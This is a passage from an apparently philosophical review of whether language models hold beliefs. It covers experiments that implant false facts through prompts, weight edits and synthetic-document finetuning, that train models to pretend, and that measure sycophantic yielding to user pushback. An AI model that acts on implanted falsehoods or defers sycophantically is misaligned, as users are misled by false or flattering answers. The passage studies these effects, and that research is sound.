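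Each item paired a general fact with an observation that seemed to contradict it. For example, one item paired the fact that young amphibians live in water with an observation of a young amphibian living on land. In one task, the model chose the better of two explanations, such as that young amphibians don't live in water or that there was more food and shelter on land. In another, it chose whether to revise the general fact or a statement that nothing unusual was going on. In a third, it wrote its own conclusion.

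| Task | How often GPT-4 kept the general fact |
|---|---|
| Choosing an explanation | 79.5% |
| Choosing which statement to revise | 15.6% |
| Writing a conclusion | 32.5% |

GPT-4 kept or gave up the general fact depending on how the question was worded, which is not how someone with a settled set of central beliefs would behave. But some of its answers were sensible. A model told that cardboard is always nonmagnetic and that someone had observed magnetic cardboard might conclude that not all cardboard is nonmagnetic, which follows if the observation is correct. In the revision task, the model could keep the fact only by rejecting a statement such as "there is no mistake in the observation", and the wording may have confused it.

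Kim and Thorne also gave samples of the questions to ten people, five for each of the first two tasks. When choosing what to revise, people protected the general facts more than GPT-4 did, though only three of the five did so more than half the time. Finally, Kim and Thorne trained the small model GPT-2 on denials of facts. It gave up general scientific facts about as easily as other facts, and slightly faster at first. These models are very old, and Kim and Thorne assumed that the facts central for us were also central for the models.

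Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, instead measured how well a belief fits with a model's other views. They used probes to sort statements into those a model believes, those it disbelieves and those on which it takes no stand. For a believed statement P, they calculated

stability(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) stays above the threshold for belief) / (number of statements x),

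where x runs over the other statements that the model doesn't disbelieve, and Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x. Suppose a model gives the same high probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but hasn't ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden. The Oslo belief is less stable, because taking Sweden seriously would undermine it. If it stayed above the threshold for nine of ten other statements, its stability would be 0.9.

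They then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged each belief three times in conversation, using 12 models and three subjects: the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. In 30 of the 36 combinations, the model's confidence in its first answer moved more for the less stable beliefs. The differences were small, and only 11 were clearly above zero after allowing for chance. Still, two beliefs with similar probabilities can apparently differ in how well they withstand a challenge, depending partly on what else the model believes. This supports Quine's picture more than Wittgenstein's, since a hinge isn't supposed to be secure because it fits with other beliefs. But the experiment covered only ordinary facts, which Wittgenstein would not have counted as hinges.

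### Resistance that comes from training

A future model might hold out for all 20 turns only because its developer trained it to resist that sort of pressure. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes training of this kind. When people asked for advice about their lives, Claude was too agreeable in 18% of conversations where they pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. The company identified common forms of pushback, such as supplying a flood of one-sided detail, and used them to write imaginary conversations about relationships. It then trained Claude on these conversations, using another copy of Claude to grade the replies.

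The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was too agreeable about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it also improved on other topics. If training had only taught it a rule for handling certain remarks about relationships, it should not have improved elsewhere. But many other things changed between the two models, so Anthropic could not say how much of the improvement came from this training.

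Sokol and colleagues think that a commitment could be central whether it came from early or late training. Its centrality depends on whether the resistance also appears under unfamiliar kinds of pressure, when challenges come in a different order, and for claims that developers had no reason to protect. If the commitment resists only familiar challenges, it is more like a rule for dealing with them.

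However, a model could resist argument on many topics without being committed to anything in particular. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models changed their answers when a user or a credible source contradicted them. In half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the user or source was right.

| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
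| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much more principled than Sonnet 5 in the first column, but it was nearly as resistant to credible sources as to users, even when changing its answer would have corrected a mistake. People with hinge commitments still change their minds about other things. A woman who can't seriously doubt that she has hands will readily accept that her friend has moved to Germany. Opus 5 may just be reluctant to change its answers.

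Shapira and colleagues found a similar side effect when they told models not to defer to users. The models also became less willing to accept what credible sources told them. The researchers then zeroed 1,000 weights that supported deference to users in two small models. These models deferred less and kept most of their other abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts and reference works. So training a model to withstand pressure could easily make it less responsive to correction in general.

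An experimenter could test whether training had produced a commitment to a particular claim by checking that the model kept the claim under new kinds of pressure and still revised its answers on ordinary matters when given good evidence. To tell a hinge from a firm belief, she would also have to supply evidence against the claim itself. For example, she could take the claim that nobody has been to Mars, show the model a series of independent reports of a landing, and record the probability it gives the claim after each one. The claim's odds should fall with every report if it is a firm belief, but if it is a hinge, Pritchard would expect the model to dismiss the reports until its wider picture of space travel changed. The model's answers alone might not reveal the difference, because in both cases it could deny the landing at first and eventually accept it.

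## Can acting on a claim be told apart from believing it?

A model's attitude to a claim is easier to identify if we know how the model acquired the claim. Nobody planned how models would come to say that the Earth is round, but an experimenter can invent a falsehood and put it in a model's prompt, its weights or its training data. Slocum and colleagues tried all three, and their results come closer than any others to showing a model that acts on a claim without believing it.

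### Three ways to plant a falsehood

The study used 24 false facts, each with a story of several paragraphs to make it coherent. Five were about events after the model's training data ended, such as the claim that Syria's government crushed the uprising of December 2024. Five were about earlier events and contradicted the training data without contradicting anything basic, such as the claim that Kansas voters removed abortion protections from their constitution in 2022, when they actually kept them. Five were technical claims that sound plausible at first, such as that Roman concrete heals its own cracks by absorbing methane. The remaining nine were absurd, and included an inverse cube law of gravity, bees that break the sound barrier, and cakes baked at 450°F.

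Most of the experiments implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. For the prompts, Slocum and colleagues had another model write 20 versions meant to be as convincing as possible, then kept the one that worked best. These prompts argued for the claim, so they differ from a simple instruction to assume 450°F.

AlphaEdit, the method used to edit the weights, finds a layer that links a subject to the information stored about it, then changes the weights there so that the model links the subject to something else. This required breaking each story into single sentences, such as one that changed the best temperature for cakes from 350°F to 450°F.

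The last method, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model further on generated documents that treat the claim as true. The training data for each claim combined 40,000 of these documents, in formats such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Models typically began to favor the false claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

### Using the fact

Three tests measured whether the models used the false claim they had been given. In one, the model did a practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven. In another, it answered a question about a consequence of the claim, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs. In the third, it roughly estimated a quantity that would be different if the claim were true, such as how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Claude 4 Sonnet then judged whether each answer fitted the false claim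 or the truth.

Prompted and finetuned models used the facts they had been given in most of the practical tasks, though less so when the facts were absurd. They also applied these facts when working out consequences and making estimates. For example, a belief in the wrong law of gravity affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets. The edited models mostly failed these tests. An edit often implanted one part of a story but not what followed from it, so by Stich's criterion of inferential integration it had not produced a belief.

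The variety of the training documents affected how widely models used the falsehood. When asked directly about cakes, models trained on paraphrases of a single story repeated it about as often as models trained on varied documents, but they used it much less elsewhere, such as when the subject was ovens.

The tests of use are somewhat lenient, because the judge looked mainly for statements that belonged to the false story. In one published example, the false fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. The task was to estimate how much universities in the northeastern United States earn from graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The finetuned model mentioned the Fibonacci theory and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also mentioned it but estimated $23 million, close to the $23.4 million estimated by the edited model, which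 didn't mention it. A model can evidently mention a claim without the claim affecting its answer much. Finetuned models also tend to bring up their implanted facts where these aren't relevant, a tendency that Slocum and colleagues reduced but did not remove.

### Under scrutiny

Four more tests asked about the facts directly. The mildest was a plain question. In another, the experimenters first told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense, according to what it actually believed. In the third, they asked the model to find the error in a passage that presented the fact as true. In the fourth, a second model argued with it over four turns.

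Under these challenges, the prompted models often dropped the facts they had been given, while the finetuned models mostly kept theirs. After the warning about finetuning, the prompted model answered that the Kansas amendment had failed and used its real name, "Value Them Both", instead of the invented one from the false story. The finetuned model repeated the invented name and the false margin of 52% to 48%. When it had to find the error in a passage about the vote, it flagged a detail about a six-week abortion ban instead of the false result.

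Extra reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, finetuned on six of the facts, still gave answers consistent with them when it reasoned for up to 1,200 tokens, and it switched positions during the reasoning at most 10% of the time. For cakes, it described 350°F as common advice but still settled on 450°F.

The absurd facts were less firmly implanted. A model finetuned on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also showed models the true and false stories side by side and asked which was more likely. For the absurd facts, neither prompted nor finetuned models reliably chose the false story.

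### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 true and false statements that sorted things into categories such as companies, artists and plants, and applied it to the implanted facts. Except on the most absurd ones, it usually classified the falsehood as true and the real fact as false, in both prompted and finetuned models. If the prompted models never really believed their facts, we might have expected those facts to look false inside the model. Adding the warning about false finetuning weakened the probe's reversal of true and false more in the prompted models than in the finetuned ones.

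A stricter probe less often mistook implanted falsehoods for truths. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained the probe to separate truths from falsehoods on 59 of the 60, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each of the others. The probe could not succeed merely by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents, since some of those documents were true.

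It detected most of the implanted falsehoods. The ones it missed had been implanted by finetuning and were about recent events. It missed all of those about events after the training data ended, and three of the five about events before then. The misses on later events are less informative, because the model had no knowledge of those events for the falsehoods to replace.

The experimenters then broke the strict probe down into features that people can interpret. Some responded to conspiracy theories and plain errors. Another responded to hypothetical questions, such as what would happen if someone pitched a baseball at 90% of the speed of light. Others responded to what is normal or conventional, probably because the synthetic documents often described the false fact as surprising. But people often believe surprising things, so a model can represent a claim differently from ordinary knowledge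 without disbelieving it.

### Weak belief, divided belief or obedience

The prompted models resemble a lawyer who accepts, in Cohen's sense, that her client is innocent. They use the claim as a premise during the job and deny it when asked what they really believe. But the warning about finetuning gives the model evidence that it has learned something false and also tells it to give its real opinion. A lawyer might answer truthfully because of the request alone. A model that had weakly believed the prompt would drop the claim because of the evidence, and a model that simply obeyed the latest instruction would also drop it.

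In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues told the original model to pretend that a false fact was true, then put it in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. It used the fact much less than finetuned models did, at least for the technical falsehoods and the false news from before the cutoff. A model that followed instructions whatever the consequences would have kept using the fact, so simple obedience is a less likely explanation. The result fits acceptance or pretence, and also a model that believes the truth and wants to follow instructions, but wants even more to avoid hurting anyone. The finetuned models behaved as believers would, since someone who thinks an answer is correct sees no danger in giving it.

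The debates fit acceptance less well. If a friend finds a hole in the client's alibi, the lawyer keeps her assumption, because she didn't adopt it on the strength of the evidence. But prompted models often gave up their facts when another model argued with them. In the published debate about Kansas, the opponent didn't cite the real result and mostly complained that a campaign for "reasonable restrictions" should not have led straight to a six-week abortion ban. By the end, the prompted model had apologised and called its story "problematic", but it hadn't said that the amendment failed. It seems to have given in to pressure, as Sokol and colleagues' models did over 20 turns.

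Weak belief is a better explanation for the inverse cube law than one might think. Suppose a passage makes five unrelated claims, and the model is 70% sure of the inverse cube law and 99% sure of each of the other four. It will use the law to solve a physics problem because it thinks the law is probably true. Now someone tells it that exactly one of the five claims is false. Before it learned this, the probability that only the law was false was 0.3 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.288, and the probability that only one of the others was false was 4 × 0.7 × 0.01 × 0.99³, or about 0.027. The model should now be 0.288/(0.288 + 0.027), or about 91%, sure that the law is the false claim.

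| Confidence in the law beforehand | Probability that the law is the error |
|---|---|
| 70% | 91% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 99% | 20% |

A single degree of belief could therefore lead a model to use the law in one conversation and identify it as the error in another. It would also explain why models seldom found the error when the implanted fact was plausible.

Other results suggest that the absurd beliefs really were weaker. One absurd claim was that programmers habitually mark code for reviewers to ignore. After finetuning on 40,000 distinct documents, the model agreed with this claim in 80% of its clear answers to plain questions. When the same amount of training used only 2,000 distinct documents, it agreed in 50%. Finetuning also worked better when the original model had assigned a higher probability to the false answer, and this probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between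 claims on most measures.

Weak belief doesn't explain the side-by-side comparison so easily. Both stories were on an equal footing there, so a model that was 70% sure of the inverse cube law should usually have chosen it. Alternatively, the model's belief may be divided, so that it uses the law from the synthetic documents in physics problems and what it learned in pre-training in the comparison. But reading the true story may also have changed the model's mind. An experimenter could check by asking many kinds of question about the model's confidence in the law, without hinting at an error in any of them. A model that is unsure of the law should report middling confidence throughout, while a model with a divided belief should be sure of the law in some settings and sure that it is false in others. Acceptance is an unlikely explanation here because nobody asked the model to assume the law.

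### Was the finetuned model pretending?

Slocum and colleagues also tried to train a model to pretend, by finetuning it on conversations whose system prompt said that certain claims were false and told it to pretend they were true. When they removed that system prompt, the model no longer endorsed the falsehoods. The same false content can therefore leave a model with something like a belief or with a pretence that stops when the instruction is removed, depending on how the model learned it. The method worked fully only with conversations. When the training texts were documents, the instruction to pretend weakened the model's endorsement of the falsehoods but did not prevent it.

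Labelling the documents as false had little effect except on the absurd facts, even though the original model could recognise the warning when asked about it. Someone who reads thousands of articles marked as fabrications shouldn't end up believing them. The model's state may still be a belief, as it could be if a knock on the head had caused it in a person, but the model didn't form it by weighing evidence.

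After finetuning, the models agreed with the false story substantially less when a simulated web search returned the true one. This sensitivity to evidence makes the finetuned facts poor candidates for hinge commitments. It doesn't show careful judgement, though, because the original model was swayed about as much when the search returned the false story.

The finetuned facts don't look like habits triggered by particular words either. Surrounding a question with up to ten distracting clauses made no difference, and models trained only on English documents also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

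### What would count as a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside models because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't carry over to models. For example, experimenters can pay a person for accurate forecasts. If she announces a probability of x, she receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Someone who is 70% sure can expect 79 cents if she says 0.7 but only 75 cents if she says 0.9, so she expects to earn more by being honest. A model can't collect the money and may not be motivated by it. Offering a chatbot points raises the same doubt. But experimenters can read and change every number that a model computes, and can restart it from the same state as often as they like.

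Their four criteria for a belief-like representation are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They ask for accuracy because true beliefs are supposed to explain why a model does well. It would be much harder to check only that the beliefs are reasonable given what the model has read, though that might seem fairer. Even accuracy can be checked only on settled questions, so nobody can use it to test a probe on whether humans have free will.

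We can test a model's coherence without knowing the answers, which is an advantage. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a model shouldn't be confident of both. However, coherence alone can't distinguish belief from consistent pretence, because claims that are true in an imaginary world are also coherent.

Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity across topics partly for the investigator's convenience. They mention that Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true statements from false ones differed even between positive and negative statements about cities.

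To illustrate use, they imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If the model recommends the newspaper after an experimenter flips its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, that representation was guiding its advice. General tests of use are difficult because what a model does also depends on its aims. For example, accurate beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker, but the two will say different things.

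In July 2026, Mendozza and Søgaard reported results on all four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They probed the residual stream (the running set of numbers that each layer of a model adds to) and single attention heads (small components that carry information from earlier words to later ones). Large models did well on accuracy, and steering them along the probes' directions reliably changed their behavior, as the use criterion requires. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects, so a failure of uniformity may sometimes be due to the probe's training. The results were especially encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have attitudes toward propositions on some standard accounts of belief.

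But a claim that a model accepted without believing could pass most of these tests. It would guide output, fit with other premises and perhaps carry the same internal mark on every subject. Ordinary test data include no instructions to assume falsehoods, so the model accepts the same sentences it believes. Only data that include assumed falsehoods could separate acceptance from belief, and Slocum and colleagues' prompts come close to supplying them. Their ordinary probe classified most of the prompted falsehoods as true. Either the prompts had briefly convinced the model, or the probe detects what a model is currently treating as true, whether or not the model believes it.

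### Should behaviour come first?

Friedman and Duede think probes are generally poorly suited to distinguishing belief from acceptance. Philosophers distinguish the two by changing the evidence or the practical stakes and watching what a person does, which a probe trained on sentences labelled true or false can't do. Such a probe couldn't reveal a divided belief either, because an investigator would have to observe the model in several contexts to know to look for one. What a probe finds also depends on the investigator's labels. In the Othello experiments, labelling squares by colour gave very different results from labelling them by whose turn it is.

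One example, borrowed from neuroscience, concerns weakly electric fish, which sense objects through distortions in an electric field they produce. Researchers had studied how the fish process signals by applying electricity to the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that whole-body signals are mainly for communication and that prey produce much narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed.

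Friedman and Duede would start with severe tests of behaviour, meaning tests that a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. The scrutiny tests are fairly severe tests of whether a model is pretending, because a model told to pretend failed them. Friedman and Duede add that we can answer many practical questions without deciding what a model believes. They describe a study by Geng and colleagues in which models gave an opinion on a topic such as banning single-use plastics, then chose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models read or debated more about the subject, both their opinions and their choices shifted, which is useful to know whether or not we call the opinions beliefs.

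The best reply is that behaviour has the same weakness. As Soter points out, someone who fully succeeds in accepting a claim can behave exactly like someone who believes it. Internal evidence can also add to what a model's other answers show. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), models took back a wrong answer only if an internal measure, taken while they were writing it, indicated that they believed it was wrong. That measure often disagreed with the models' answers to separate factual questions, and using steering to alter it changed whether they took the answer back.

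A fragile internal representation can still be useful. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, studied the representations that models use to work out what somebody believes. The representations were brittle when the prompt changed, but targeted edits to them still corrected wrong inferences.

The dispute is partly about whether to study a model's internals or its behaviour first. Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use already requires a link to behaviour, and Friedman and Duede accept that work on internals can produce important results. Herrmann and Levinstein started with internals mainly because models displayed so little behaviour, which is less true now that language agents can carry out long tasks. Keeling and Street (2024) raise a more general doubt in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. They find it plausible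 that models have degrees of belief, but warn that the experimental techniques used to measure them may not track the truth. If they don't, most of the reported figures would be wrong even if models do have degrees of belief.

The technical falsehoods, such as the one about Roman concrete, show why both kinds of evidence are necessary. Finetuned models used these claims and mostly defended them, so on behaviour alone the claims look like ordinary beliefs. The strict probe still picked them out, but it couldn't show whether the model regarded them as doubtful or only as surprising. An experimenter could weaken the internal feature for hypothetical scenarios, separately weaken the features for what is normal, and see which change affected the model's answers about concrete.

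### Criteria for the other attitudes

Nobody appears to have proposed a comparable set of criteria for acceptance, alief or hinge commitments. Without one, a probe that fails as a measure of belief just counts as a failure, even if it has found something else. Adapting Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria to acceptance and alief might give something like this:

| Criterion | Belief | Acceptance | Alief |
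|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | mostly true where the model should know | may be false by the model's own lights | follows appearances |
| Coherence | fits the model's other beliefs | fits the other premises of the task | may ignore the word "not" |
| Uniformity | same mark on every subject | same mark in every task with an assumption | may vary from cue to cue |
| Use | until the evidence changes | until the purpose ends | whenever the cue appears |

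Some early truth probes failed on negated sentences. A representation that responds to "Paris is not the capital of France" much as it does to "Paris is the capital of France" isn't a belief about France. But Rozin's participants were wary of a bottle labelled "not sodium cyanide", and Gendler took this similar insensitivity to negation as a sign of alief. If such a representation also influenced what a model wrote after the model had correctly denied the claim, it would be a reasonable candidate for an alief in the looser sense that leaves out feeling.

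To find acceptance, an investigator would need to find two representations at once. While the oven chatbot writes 450°F, one should still mark 350°F as true, and the other should mark 450°F as the figure to use. The feature for hypothetical scenarios is a possible starting point for finding the second, but it came from a probe trained to detect falsehoods, and people often accept claims they think are probably true.

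Hinge commitments are the hardest to fit into the table. If Moyal-Sharrock is right that they are ways of acting, there may be no internal feature that identifies them. Even if Pritchard is right that they have propositional content, the criteria would have to distinguish a hinge internally from a belief that the model is merely very sure of. Herrmann and Levinstein also leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time.
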